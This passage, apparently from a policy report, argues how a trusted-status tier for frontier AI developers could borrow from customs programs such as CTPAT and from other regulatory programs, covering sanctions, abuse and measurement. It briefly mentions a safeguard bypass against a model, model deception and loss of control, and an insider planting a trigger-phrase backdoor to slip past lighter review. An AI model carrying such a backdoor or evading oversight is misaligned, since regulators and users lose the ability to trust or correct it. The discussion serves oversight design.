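A greater weakness is the definition of a critical safety incident. It covers tampering with model weights or stealing them, loss of control of a model, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. In June, a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to restrict that leading model. Nobody had stolen the weights and no catastrophe had followed, so the bill probably wouldn't have required a 72-hour report. Anyone could submit a report voluntarily, but the bill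 requires officials to review only those from developers, so they could ignore a warning from an outside researcher.

A tier should therefore require more than the bill does. It could make members report any serious bypass of their safeguards, any required safety test they skipped and any attempted theft of model weights that got past the first line of defense. Officials would get more reports than they could investigate in full, so they would need the written criteria that CBP lacked.

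### Matching the sanction to the incident

After an incident, a regulator has to decide whether the company still deserves lighter treatment and, separately, whether it was to blame. The first question is more urgent. If thieves have stolen a developer's weights, the regulator can no longer assume that its security is good, even if the thieves were exceptionally skilled. The regulator could pause the developer's benefits while it investigates and decide on any punishment later.

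| Trigger | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A late report with no sign of concealment | A full review of the next release | A timely record until then |
| An IVO's supplemental report that safeguards are no longer adequate | A pause in faster review for the affected models | The IVO confirms that the remedy works |
| Theft of weights or loss of control of a model | A pause in all benefits | An investigation and an outside check of the repairs |
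| Concealment, or a false statement to an auditor | Removal | A new application after a fixed period, such as two years |

The pause should be automatic unless an official decides otherwise and records the reason. Under CBP's practice, by contrast, the air carrier kept its benefits when staff took no action. An automatic pause will sometimes be unfair, so officials should have a short deadline, perhaps ten days, to decide whether to continue it.

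Strict sanctions may lead companies to report fewer incidents. Suppose a developer that reports an incident temporarily loses its benefits, which costs it $20 million. If it hides the incident, officials have a 25 percent chance of finding out. If they do, the developer loses the same $20 million and also pays the bill's fine for late reporting, which can reach $1 million a day.

- If officials would find out after 30 days, hiding costs an average of 0.25 × ($20 million + $30 million) = $12.5 million, so the developer saves money by keeping quiet.
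- If they would find out after 90 days, hiding costs an average of 0.25 × ($20 million + $90 million) = $27.5 million, so it does better to report.

If developers that report promptly lost their benefits for only half as long, reporting would cost them $10 million and be the cheaper choice in both cases. A regulator could safely shorten the loss of benefits this way when the developer has already fixed the fault. It shouldn't restore faster review to a developer whose model weights are still exposed, however honest the company has been.

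Officials would also have to re-examine models that the developer released under lighter review. If an investigation found that staff had skipped safety tests for a year, officials would need to review every model from that year again. Customs has no close equivalent, because the previous year's shipments have already been delivered and unpacked. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident, and officials running a trusted tier could use that power to re-examine earlier models.

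### Appeal and return

The bill's rules for emergency orders are a good model for appeals. A developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Commerce Department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. It would also have to share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order.

A suspended developer could go without benefits for those 40 days, because it would only return to the ordinary review that other companies face. At the median pace of releases, a mistaken suspension would affect about one model. Losing faster review for that long is tolerable, but a suspension should never remove a developer's protection from lawsuits over harm that occurred while it still had the status.

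The bill would also require each emergency order to state what would end it, and officials would have 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift it. A suspension notice could work the same way, setting a condition the company can prove it has met, such as passing a second break-in test by outside specialists. "Improve security" would be too vague. Officials could then restore the benefits one at a time, starting with reduced paperwork and ending with shorter testing. This gradual return would also strengthen the deterrent.

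### Suspending a lab the government depends on

The Fable 5 case shows that the government will act against a leading AI developer. The Commerce Department's directive was far harsher than a suspension from a voluntary tier would be, though officials lifted it within three weeks. Officials who act on an urgent security fear may still hesitate over a dull but important finding, such as a developer repeatedly failing to finish its safety tests.

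The Boeing and chipmaker cases suggest that governments find it easier to withdraw a privilege when the company can keep working without it. The FAA issued Boeing's certificates itself, and the Commerce Department planned to replace the chipmakers' general permission with licenses. A suspended AI developer should likewise be able to keep selling its existing models and submit new ones for ordinary review. Officials could then suspend a developer without cutting off their own agencies' access to its models.

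Regulators would need enough staff to do the extra reviews when they suspend a developer's trusted status. Suppose a trusted developer normally gets full reviews for three of its seven releases a year. If suspension requires a full review for all seven, officials have four more 30-day reviews to do, or 120 days of work for one team. A regulator that hired only enough staff to review developers while they are trusted might leave a developer in the tier because it couldn't handle the extra reviews. It could avoid this by keeping some reviewers in reserve and charging suspended developers for the additional work.

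With only about six leading developers, every suspension would also be a major news story. Officials who had vetted the company would be admitting that they might have been wrong, and the agencies that used its models would probably argue for leniency. Conversely, an administration could suspend a developer because its executives had criticised the president, and call it a safety decision. Published criteria and written findings would help with both problems, as would giving the decision to officials who neither buy the models nor vetted the company.

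Smaller sanctions would make the larger ones easier to use. A regulator whose only sanction is to expel one of the country's most important companies from the program may never use it. If the regulator regularly orders a full review after a late report or delays a benefit because of an unfinished repair, developers and officials will get used to status changing with the evidence.

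## Keeping bad actors from using the status

Officials can suspend a company only after they notice a problem, and people who abuse trusted status try to hide it. A dishonest company can join to get the lighter checks. Outsiders or corrupt employees can exploit an honest member without its managers' knowledge. Someone can use a member's identity to pass off a shipment as the member's own. And a company that deserved its status when it joined can become dishonest later. These four kinds of abuse need different defenses. Stricter vetting may keep out a dishonest applicant, but it won't protect an honest trucking company from a drug gang that threatens its drivers.

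### Companies that join in order to cheat

The executives of a trusted company may themselves abuse its status. Prosecutors alleged that the chief executive and chief financial officer of a California freight company ran a smuggling scheme, according to FreightWaves' *California freight forwarder charged with smuggling billions in goods*. The company was a bonded carrier, which allowed it to move foreign goods through the United States to other countries. ICE, the US immigration and customs enforcement agency, says the companies involved allegedly made millions of false or misleading statements to customs officials and used shell companies in Mexico to hide their real customers.

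These are allegations, and bonded status isn't the same as CTPAT membership. But if the allegations are true, a site visit would probably have achieved little, because the people who chose the documents and showed the inspector around would have reported to the people running the scheme.

Customs can also admit individuals it should have turned away. The program behind the FAST lanes at land borders vets truck drivers as well as carriers. Judicial Watch's *"Expedited Border Crossing" For Drivers Tied To Terrorism, Drug Smuggling* describes a Homeland Security inspector general's audit, which found that CBP had failed for years to exclude high-risk drivers. Judicial Watch is a campaign group that favors strong headlines, and "tied to" could mean anything from a conviction to a chance acquaintance.

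Nobody has published a count of companies that joined CTPAT dishonestly, and GAO expressly left fraud out of its 2026 audit. Smugglers may not need to set up their own companies, though. A senior Mexican customs official told the newspaper El Norte that smugglers had once created fly-by-night firms but now used major trucking companies, according to a 2009 Associated Press story carried by Fox News. A company with years of clean crossings is more useful to a smuggler than a new one that still has to pass vetting.

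### Honest members that criminals use

At the time of that story, most trucks in CTPAT paused at the border for about 20 seconds, and nine in ten crossed without anyone looking at their cargo. Officers still found eight tons of marijuana in members' trucks in one week in April. Heavy Duty Trucking, citing the same story, gives a total of 13 tons over three weeks.

Mexican trucking companies made up 6 percent of members but accounted for half of the 71 security violations in the previous two years, about 16 times the rate of other members. Location explains at least some of this, because these companies work on a border where traffickers are active. Stephen Flynn of the Council on Foreign Relations said that drivers have to choose between accepting a bribe and being shot, whatever their employers have promised the US government.

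Membership may have made carriers more likely targets for smugglers. CBP kept the list of members secret, but some companies advertised their status to attract customers, and smugglers could see those advertisements. A trade lawyer near San Diego described a Mexican carrier that wanted to join and then pulled out. The lawyer suspected that some truckers didn't want to become more attractive targets than their competitors.

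CBP responded by fully inspecting Mexican truckers every year, instead of every three years as it does for other members. Annual inspections can keep a company's fences and cameras in order, but the program's truck-tracking requirement is more useful for protecting a driver on the road. A customs broker with offices along the Texas border told the Associated Press about cases where a Mexican carrier noticed one of its trucks making an unscheduled stop and called US customs.

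The problem persists. GAO found that most suspensions and removals in fiscal years 2020 through 2024 followed incidents at the southwest border, among cases where CBP recorded the location. Many records are incomplete, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The best-documented case at sea involves Mediterranean Shipping Company (MSC), a CTPAT member that operated the container ship MSC Gayane. In 2019, crew members used the ship in a scheme involving about 20 tons of cocaine. Eight pleaded guilty, according to FreightWaves' *20 tons of coke = 40+ years in prison for MSC container-ship crew*. A judge sentenced the ship's fourth engineer to five years and ten months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Prosecutors accused the chief mate, the second in command, of using that position to help the scheme.

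CTPAT requires carriers to have security procedures, but senior officers have to enforce them on board. If those officers take part in a crime, the procedures offer very little protection. Head office may follow every rule and still have no reliable source of information about the ship.

CBP suspended MSC's status and restored it after completing an investigation. According to Panjiva's *MSC Suffers Cocaine Hangover as Handling Falls, Status Reinstated*, MSC's shipments into the United States fell 5.6 percent year over year in August 2019, compared with 0.7 percent for all container lines, and its shipments from Central and South America fell 38.6 percent. A customs expert quoted in FreightWaves' *MSC loses preferred customs status over cocaine bust on ship* had expected little effect on trade because the program was voluntary and MSC could keep operating. Panjiva's figures suggest that the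 expert underestimated the effect, but they cover one month, and some customers may have left because of the cocaine rather than the lost status.

Vetting both the company and the driver doesn't solve the problem either. Overdrive's *'Trusted' driver busted with $235,000 in cocaine at border* describes a FAST driver for a CTPAT carrier whose truck held 19 pounds of suspected cocaine. Officers found it because one of them had sent the truck for a second inspection. FreightWaves' *FAST driver caught with large drug shipment* describes another case, in which the officer at the entry booth noticed that a FAST driver seemed nervous, and a scan and search then turned up drugs. Both discoveries depended on officers still being able to inspect trusted trucks.

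### False use of a member's identity

Customs computers identify a company by its registration number or code. If someone else uses that number or code, the company's good record may protect a shipment the company knows nothing about.

In 2019 Indian investigators arrested a trader in Navi Mumbai for allegedly letting a gold-smuggling ring use the trader's importer code. Officers had already seized about 19 kilograms of gold, worth 55 million rupees, according to TNN's *Rs 5.5 crore gold smuggling ring busted* (2019). There is no indication that the trader held trusted status, but a trusted program would have the same weakness, since officials could vet a code's owner thoroughly and learn nothing about the people using it.

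A customs authority could automatically notify members of every shipment declared in their name and let them reject any they don't recognise. Large importers would need software to compare the notices with their orders. This would expose identity theft quickly, but it wouldn't stop a member from renting out its code and confirming every shipment.

### Members that change after admission

The MSC Gayane's chief mate had joined the company in 2008 and worked up to the post. Nobody could have predicted a crime in 2019 from a background check at hiring. Companies can also change after they are vetted, through a sale, a new chief executive or a shortage of money. Because CBP may wait up to four years between validations, a buyer could acquire a validated company and its benefits long before a specialist next visited.

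There is little public evidence of companies whose conduct changed after a sale. Customs was late to act against the air carrier that stayed in CTPAT through dozens of incidents, but GAO doesn't report whether the carrier's security had declined or had been poor from the start. Customs needs to know which in order to decide whether to check members more often or screen applicants better.

### VAT fraud under the EU's simplified procedures

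People have also exploited lighter customs treatment in the EU. Importers normally owe value-added tax (VAT) when goods enter the union. The European Court of Auditors (2025) examined two procedures that relax this rule. Under customs procedure 42, an importer pays no VAT on arrival if the goods are going to another member state. The import one-stop shop gives similar relief at the border to online sellers of goods worth under €150.

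The goods imported this way from 2021 to 2023 were worth around €260 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*. The auditors found significant VAT losses in their sample, but neither they nor the European Commission could quantify the total. The EU's VAT gap from all causes was €89.3 billion in 2022, but nobody knows how much of it came from these imports.

The main fault was that countries granted the exemption without making sure importers had met its conditions. Under procedure 42, they couldn't be sure that goods went on to another member state. They also didn't systematically compare import data with the sales traders reported, and often didn't verify who was behind a VAT number, according to VATCalc's *European Court of Auditors*. Of the five countries examined, only Belgium had a strategy for dealing with fraud in the one-stop shop. Traders that broke VAT rules could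 continue their customs operations.

Wahl (2025), in *ECA*, lists the proposed remedies, including more uniform rules, closer cooperation between tax and customs authorities, and a study of whether to require proof of transport. The Commission accepted some recommendations only in part, because they would need new EU legislation.

The audit concerns AEOs only indirectly. The tax exemption described in Eurofiscalis' *Customs procedure 42* depends on sending the goods on to another member state, and companies don't need AEO status to use it. Some users may well be AEOs, but the auditors examined the procedures, not the AEO program, so their results don't give a fraud rate for trusted traders.

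The audit is still a useful warning about granting benefits before the evidence arrives. A vetted-developer tier might let a company release a model if it promises to file its remaining test results within a month. If no one checks whether the results arrive, a developer could gain by never running the tests.

### How to read the 1 percent figure

GAO's headline numbers could make CTPAT members look dozens of times safer than other companies. CBP recorded about 215,000 security incidents in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. Members bring in roughly half of US imports by value, but they were involved in only about 2,200 of those incidents, or 1 percent. About 4 percent of members had any recorded incident.

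That would be a mistake, first because express parcels made up 81 percent of the total. A company that imports car parts by the shipload is very different from someone who mails fake handbags one at a time. Without express parcels, about 41,000 incidents remain, and the members' 2,200 incidents are 5 percent of those. The real share could be somewhat lower, since some of the members' incidents may also have involved express parcels.

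The picture changes further when the figures are split by type of transport:

| Transport | All recorded incidents | Entries for CTPAT carriers | Entries as a share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial air | 21,636 | 888 | 4% |
| Commercial sea | 10,696 | 654 | 6% |
| Commercial truck | 4,475 | 310 | 7% |
| Rail | 323 | 208 | 64% |

These percentages are rough comparisons, not true shares, because the two columns come from different records. The totals come from SEACATS, the seizure database, which leaves out incidents in which officers seized nothing. The members' figures come from the program's incident log, which also draws on other systems. The log can count one seizure several times, and it omits incidents that members reported themselves or that field offices discovered.

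GAO's examples of member incidents include a rail carrier that transported two people into the country illegally. SEACATS records an immigration violation only if officers also seized something, so a case like that could be counted among the members' incidents but missing from the total. Such cases may account for much of rail's 64 percent. That figure may also be high because few railways cross the border, if most of them are members.

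Changes in recording distort the figures even more. In fiscal year 2023 the log had 37 entries for sea carriers, equal to 1.7 percent of the 2,170 sea incidents overall. The next year it had 417, equal to 17.7 percent of 2,351. Sea carriers are unlikely to have become ten times worse in a year when the number of sea incidents hardly changed. CBP officials say members' incidents rose fourfold overall because the log began to cover fentanyl precursor chemicals and small trademark violations.

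The old practice had made the program look better than it was. From 2020 through 2023, the log had two entries for intellectual property violations, while SEACATS recorded about 76,500 incidents involving counterfeit goods. In 2024 the log had 374 such entries. So for four of the five years, the 1 percent figure came from comparing a log that left out nearly all counterfeits with a total in which counterfeits were the largest category.

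The comparison is fairer for drugs, because the program logged them throughout. Members had about 1,300 drug entries, including medicines, equal to 2 percent of the 63,372 drug incidents in SEACATS. Entries in the log's main drug category fell from 355 in 2021 to 99 in 2024, while drug incidents overall rose by about half. The drop could be a real improvement. It could also have happened because staff put some of the new chemical seizures under "other", which jumped from 16 entries to 371 in the final year.

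Even perfect records would be biased, because officers can only record what they find. Suppose members and nonmembers each ship a million containers, and 1 in 1,000 in both groups contains contraband. If officers randomly open 1 percent of members' containers and 5 percent of nonmembers', they will find about 10 loads among members and 50 among nonmembers. Members will look five times safer even though both groups ship contraband at the same rate.

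The data indicate that most recorded contraband doesn't involve CTPAT members. They can't show that a member's container is safer than a similar nonmember's, let alone that membership made it safer.

### The same abuses among AI developers

An AI developer that joined a vetted-developer tier while hiding bad test results would be much like a trader that joins a trusted-trader program to smuggle. A corrupt employee could exploit an honest developer, as the crew of the MSC Gayane exploited MSC. Stealing a member's model would be the equivalent of using a member's identity, because the thief would get a model that officials have cleared without the company or the safeguards that earned the clearance. A new owner or chief executive could also cut the safety practices on which the status was based.

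| Threat | Main safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hides test results | Whistleblower protection | Time spent on mistaken reports |
| Thieves copy the model | Security tests | Specialist fees, and a record of weaknesses that others could steal |
| An insider tampers with the model | Unannounced review | Interrupted work and wider access to secrets |
| The owner or leadership changes | Ownership disclosure | Extra reviews after harmless changes |

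#### Hidden results

The more limited audits assume that a company is telling the truth, so they are a weak defense against a dishonest one. The company's employees know more than the auditors do. Suppose ten people know that a model failed a safety test and that managers have hidden the result. If each has a 5 percent chance of telling the regulator, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 15 percent, the chance that the regulator finds out rises to about 80 percent.

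In practice, colleagues influence one another, and managers can limit who sees the result. If only two people know the result, the same protection gives the regulator a 28 percent chance. A tier should therefore require developers to share test results with a reasonably large group, including people outside the team that wants to release the model.

Whistleblower protection has to cover employees who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong, or few will risk reporting. Officials will then receive some mistaken reports and perhaps a few malicious ones. They would also need a secure way to receive confidential material, so that a worried engineer doesn't have to either stay silent or email trade secrets to a general inbox.

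#### Stolen models

Trusted status makes a Mexican truck more attractive to smugglers, but it probably doesn't make an AI model much more attractive to thieves, who want the model for what it can do, whatever its developer's status. Keeping the membership secret, as CBP does, would be pointless with only about six leading developers. The tier would help by making good security a condition of its benefits.

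Outside specialists can test that security by trying to break in. They should also start some tests with an ordinary employee's access, because a company may keep strangers out and still let any engineer copy the weights. The fees are small compared with the value of a frontier model. The testers' report is a bigger concern because it would show attackers the company's weaknesses, and a regulator that collected reports from all the leading developers would become an attractive target. Officials could read the full reports on the developers' premises and keep only a list of required repairs.

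#### Insiders

Tampering is the AI threat most like hiding drugs in a trusted truck. An employee could train a model to misbehave when it receives a certain phrase, without the developer's managers knowing. If the model got a shorter review because of the developer's status, officials would have less time to find the hidden behavior.

CBP gives companies 30 days' notice before a validation visit, which is long enough for a guilty employee to prepare. Reviewers who arrived unannounced could choose recent changes to a model, ask who made and approved each one, and check whether the records agree. Requiring two people to approve every important change would make the reviewers' work easier, though it would slow down the engineers. Random selection would help for the same reasons it does in customs.

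Four such reviews a year, each occupying ten employees for three days, would take 120 working days, or about half of one employee's working year. A large developer could easily spare that time. It would probably worry more about reviewers seeing its research methods, so officials should use a small group who have already passed security checks and can't take a job with a competitor soon afterwards.

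#### New owners and leaders

A developer should have to disclose who controls it when it applies for the status, and report any change within a few days. Disclosure is easy, but deciding how to respond to a change is hard, because most changes of leadership have nothing to do with safety.

Officials could give a developer's next model a full 30-day review whenever control of the company changes or a new chief executive takes over. If each of six developers had one such change every three years, one team would spend 60 days a year on the extra reviews. Requiring a review after any change among senior executives or large investors would be less practical. If each developer had two of those changes a year, the team would spend 360 days a year on the reviews. The narrower rule would, however, miss the departure of a safety chief on whom the company's practices depended. Officials could ask for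 notice of that too, and interview the person who left before deciding whether to do anything more.

Ownership records also won't show whether the same executives have changed their minds about safety. A developer running short of money may cut its safety team without selling any shares. The tier could require members to report large cuts in the staff or computing power used for safety testing. Companies would dislike this, since some cuts are the result of better tools. But they would have a chance to explain, and officials would learn of the cuts before the next scheduled audit.

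## Measuring whether a program improves safety

Members of a vetted-developer tier might have fewer safety incidents than other developers because the program made them more careful. The difference might also be due to selection, meaning that careful companies were the ones that joined because they already met the criteria and had little to fear from an audit. A regulator needs to separate these two explanations to know whether its program improves safety.

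### How selection alone produces a good record

Imagine 100 importers and a trusted status program that changes nobody's behavior. Half the importers are careful, and each has a 10 percent chance of a security incident each year. The other half are careless, and each has a 40 percent chance. All the careful importers join, along with ten careless ones that get through the vetting.

| | Careful | Careless | Expected incidents a year | Incident rate |
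|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 10 | 9 | 15% |
| Nonmembers | 0 | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The members' incident rate is less than half the nonmembers', although the program prevented nothing.

A trusted status program that sorts companies without changing their behavior can still be useful to a customs authority, which learns which containers it can safely open less often. An AI regulator with only about six leading developers to examine would gain much less from sorting them, so it would need the program to change what they do.

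Comparing the same companies before and after they join removes the lasting differences between careful and careless ones. But other things change in the meantime, such as scanning technology and smugglers' methods. Economists therefore subtract the change among nonmembers over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences:

*effect = (members after − members before) − (nonmembers after − nonmembers before)*

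This helps only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the program. Suppose better scanners deter smugglers and cut every importer's incident rate by a fifth. The members' rate falls from 15 to 12 percent and the nonmembers' from 40 to 32. The formula gives −3 − (−8) = +5 percentage points, which would suggest that joining made members worse. In proportional terms, both groups improved by 20 percent and the program had no effect. An analyst has to choose between the two calculations, preferably before seeing the results.

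The timing of a company's application can also mislead evaluators. A company that normally has four incidents a year may apply for status after a year with nine, when its managers are worried. It will probably have fewer the next year whether or not it joins.

### What customs authorities measured

In October 2007 CBP began collecting data on 16 proposed measures of CTPAT's performance, such as how quickly staff reviewed applications, how often members' cargo was examined, and whether members intended to stay. GAO found in 2008 that none of CBP's measures showed whether members had improved the security of their supply chains, even though improving it was one of the program's goals.

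In one of the few measures with published results, CBP examined members' cargo 3.5 times less often than nonmembers' in fiscal year 2007, exactly its target. This shows how much CBP reduced scrutiny of members, but not whether they deserved the reduction. CBP also tracked the share of validations that ended in suspension or removal, with a target of at least 95 percent compliance, so a specialist who overlooked faults would have made the program look better.

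CBP also paid for a survey by the University of Virginia. Of nearly 6,000 members, 29 percent replied, and almost a third of those thought the benefits outweighed the costs. More than half of the non-importers that responded had joined because their business partners required it. Over half of all respondents called better cargo security an extremely important intangible benefit, but the survey collected opinions and wasn't designed to measure security.

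GAO accepted that deterrence is hard to measure, since a smuggler who gives up leaves no record. It suggested that CBP count the weaknesses that members fixed after a validation or one of their own inspections. Members might have fixed these weaknesses without CTPAT, but the count reflects the program's purpose much better than the speed of CBP's paperwork does.

CBP responded by working on output measures, which track what a program does, such as the repairs it orders, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. GAO also closed its 2005 recommendation on outcome-based measures, which track the results of those actions, after CBP took steps to develop some.

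Yet in January 2026 GAO found that CBP hadn't published a strategic plan for CTPAT since November 2004. The SAFE Port Act requires a five-year plan with outcome-based goals. It also requires an annual workload plan, which CBP lacked too. Senior officials had told CTPAT staff not to write a five-year plan because the Office of Field Operations would include the program in its own, but that office didn't have a plan either. Officials said they intended to set milestones, and gave the example of taking part in more events about supply chain security. GAO pointed out that proper measures could show that members' incidents hadn't improved, in which case CBP shouldn't be lowering their risk scores.

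CBP then produced a five-year plan in February 2026 and an annual work plan in April, and by May it had satisfied GAO on all six of the audit's recommendations. Staff will now check a random sample of incident records every quarter, including incidents that members report themselves. The five-year plan has four priority areas: benefits for members, modern processes and analytics, operational improvements, and international engagement. Each area has outcomes and measures, but the security of members' supply chains is not itself one of the four. Given what followed the earlier recommendations, it would be wise to wait for the data before concluding that CBP has solved the problem.

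The EU has had similar trouble with its Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) program. The European Court of Auditors' *Opérateurs économiques agréés* (2023), the French edition of its audit, reports that the program had no quantified targets. The EU-wide indicators covered a few simple quantities, such as the share of trade involving AEOs and the share of customs checks carried out on them, and both shares could rise without any trader becoming safer.

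The auditors nevertheless concluded that the program strengthens supply chain security, and said that AEOs commit markedly fewer infringements than other traders. Customs rejects applicants with serious or repeated infringements, so selection alone would produce that difference. Some of the clean records are also less certain than they look, because when one country asks another about an applicant and gets no reply within 80 days, it presumes that the applicant meets the criteria in question. Authorities in 15 countries left 94 of 1,071 such requests (9 percent) unanswered. The European Commission agreed to work with the member states to improve the performance measures, with a target date of 2025.

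### A study of Mexican exporters

Good comparisons of members and nonmembers are rare in customs. One early study of CTPAT, *A voluntary logistics security program and international supply chain partnership*, was based on interviews with five companies: three importers, a customs broker and a freight company. Interviews with so few companies can show how they carried out the program, but can't be used to estimate its effect.

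The evidence from Mexico is much better, though it is mostly about trade. *Trust No One?* (Carballo, Schaur and Volpe Martincus, 2016) examined the country's AEO program, which granted its first certification in March 2012 and had more than 400 members by 2014. Members made up 1.4 percent of Mexican exporters but sold about 40 percent of the country's exports, so comparing them with the average exporter would have been misleading. The study mainly compared them with companies that held an older trusted status, which had no security requirements. About 97 percent of AEO members had previously held that status.

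The researchers had records of every Mexican export from 2009 to 2014. They compared how each company's sales of each product to each country changed when the company shipped with and without AEO certification. Because companies obtained certification at different times of year, some of a company's products shipped with it in a given year and others without it. The researchers could therefore account for anything that affected the whole company that year, such as better management or rapid growth.

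Certification was associated with fewer physical inspections, faster clearance and higher exports. Carballo and colleagues estimate the gain in export growth at 73 percent, or about 2.8 percentage points on top of average annual growth of 3.8 percent. The result held when they compared only companies certified within a year of one another. They also ran a placebo test that moved certification dates one or two years earlier, and it supported the main finding.

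The study may overstate the effect of certification. It counts a product as certified in a given year if the company shipped it at least once after joining, and a product shipped weekly is more likely to meet that condition than one shipped yearly. A product whose sales were already growing would ship more often and be more likely to count as certified, so existing sales growth could look like an effect of certification.

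The study's most useful finding for a regulator, reported in a footnote, is that the companies that would later join the program already had fewer customs irregularities than others from 2009 to 2011, before it admitted anyone. The researchers take this as a sign that the program picked trustworthy companies. It is also direct evidence of selection, because a program can't have caused good behavior before it existed. Cost may encourage this pattern, since a company that already has good security has less to buy. In a survey of about 140 AEOs in Latin America, which the study cites, certification cost anywhere from under $5,000 to more than $1 million, depending largely on how much a company had to improve and the size of its facilities.

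The Mexican data also record whether officers found an irregularity in each shipment. Researchers could use the same design to test whether irregularities fell after certification, but they would have to adjust for the lower inspection rate.

### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

Workplace and pollution regulators have run similar programs, and researchers have studied some of them more closely. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) created its Voluntary Protection Programs in 1982 for worksites with exemplary safety systems. Members are exempt from routine inspections, although OSHA still investigates complaints and deaths.

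GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) reports that membership doubled from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. After a death, OSHA's regional staff were supposed to review the site's safety system and decide whether the site should stay in the program. GAO examined the files of 30 member sites where workers had died since 2000 and found no record that staff had done this. Some sites kept their status even though serious safety failings had contributed to the deaths.

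A death doesn't prove that a site is badly run, and large sites will have more deaths than small ones with equally good practices. But OSHA couldn't say whether the program as a whole improved safety either. It had set no goals or measures for the program's performance. It had commissioned an evaluation after GAO asked for one in 2004, but GAO found serious flaws in the evaluation's design.

### The EPA's Performance Track

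The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its National Environmental Performance Track in 2000. The program was much like a trusted status program for AI developers. To join, a facility needed a good compliance record and a system for managing its environmental effects, and it had to promise measurable improvements beyond what the law required. In return, the EPA publicly recognized the facility, made it a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some of its reporting duties.

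In *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), the EPA's inspector general checked 30 members of the Performance Track program. Only two had kept all their promises, which they had chosen themselves. Most of the sampled members had better records on compliance and toxic releases than their sectors' averages, but some had worse ones. The better records could have come from selection rather than the program, since the EPA had screened applicants for past violations.

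Coglianese and Nash (2014) concluded in *Performance Track's Postmortem* that the EPA never had the evidence to support its claims about members' performance. Members differed from nonmembers most clearly in their interest in recognition and in dealing with regulators and their communities. Such companies are pleasant to work with, and an agency can easily mistake that for good environmental performance.

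The Obama administration's new EPA administrator, Lisa Jackson, ended the program in spring 2009. Environmental groups had long criticised it as publicity for polluters, and a Philadelphia Inquirer investigation had made the same criticism a few months earlier. The change of government contributed to the decision, so the closure didn't prove that the program had failed. But after almost nine years, its defenders had no convincing estimate of how much pollution it had prevented.

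### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's main trade association required members to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. In the early years, members didn't need outside certification and the association didn't expel companies for breaking the codes.

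*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the program using data on 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. It compared toxic emissions at members' and nonmembers' plants, adjusting for size and type of industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, the reverse of what happened in Mexico. After joining, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox suggest that, without penalties, weak performers could join for the reputation and leave the work of improving to others.

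Later research also found that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution, but it did find a reduction in accidents. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for companies' choice to join and estimated that the program raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside it. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that the program prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

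These results are compatible. An explosion harms the company's own staff and equipment, while pollution mostly harms its neighbors. Managers may have adopted the codes that also protected the company. Similarly, an AI developer has stronger reasons to prevent the theft of its model weights than to prevent harm to strangers, so a regulator that measured only security could miss a failure to prevent that harm.

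### Features that went with improvement

The evidence is strongest for outside checks. ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's environmental effects, and companies need an outside audit to get certified. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified American facilities cut their emissions faster than uncertified ones, after adjusting for which facilities chose to join. An auditor can also withhold the certificate from a company that doesn't follow the standard, which early Responsible Care had no good way to do.

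The strongest evidence comes from inspections that companies didn't choose. California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly selected worksites in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these worksites with similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent after an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Selection can't easily explain this, because the agency, not the employer, chose which worksites to inspect. A program that excuses members from such inspections may therefore remove something that was making them safer.

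Specific requirements probably help too. Responsible Care had codes aimed at preventing accidents, and accidents fell. But the programs differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute their results to any single feature. For example, outside audits might have worked in ISO 14001 partly because customers demanded the certificate.

### What could be measured for a handful of AI developers

Counting catastrophes would be useless because there are so few companies and disasters are rare. If each of six developers had a 1 percent chance of a major disaster every year, a program that halved the risk would prevent one about every 33 years on average. A regulator would have to measure more frequent events. It should start before granting anyone status, because it can't reconstruct a baseline later. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the Joint Commitment could collect that baseline.

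#### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an engineer noticing at the last moment that a dangerous model was about to go out without its filters. Near misses are common enough to count. The trouble is that a company with a healthier attitude to safety reports more of them:

| | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses that happened | 100 | 60 |
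| Share reported | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 36 |

If a developer starts reporting a larger share of its near misses, reports can rise from 20 to 36 (80 percent) while the real number falls from 100 to 60 (40 percent). An auditor can partly correct for this by searching internal records independently. If the auditor finds 25 near misses and the developer had reported 15 of them, the reporting rate is about 60 percent, so the true total behind 36 reports is probably about 60. This method works badly for events that left no trace in the records, because neither the developer nor the auditor will find them.

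#### Audit findings closed on time

Measuring the share of audit findings that a developer closes by the deadline follows GAO's suggestion for CTPAT and takes little extra work once audits exist. But the result can be badly misleading. A developer that closes 18 of 20 findings on time scores 90 percent, even if the other two are an unprotected copy of its model weights and a skipped safety test. Officials should report serious findings separately and count one as closed only when an outsider has confirmed the repair. An auditor who wants to be rehired may still describe serious problems as minor. Developers outside the tier may have no audits, in which case officials can't compare them with members on this measure.

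#### Staggered entry

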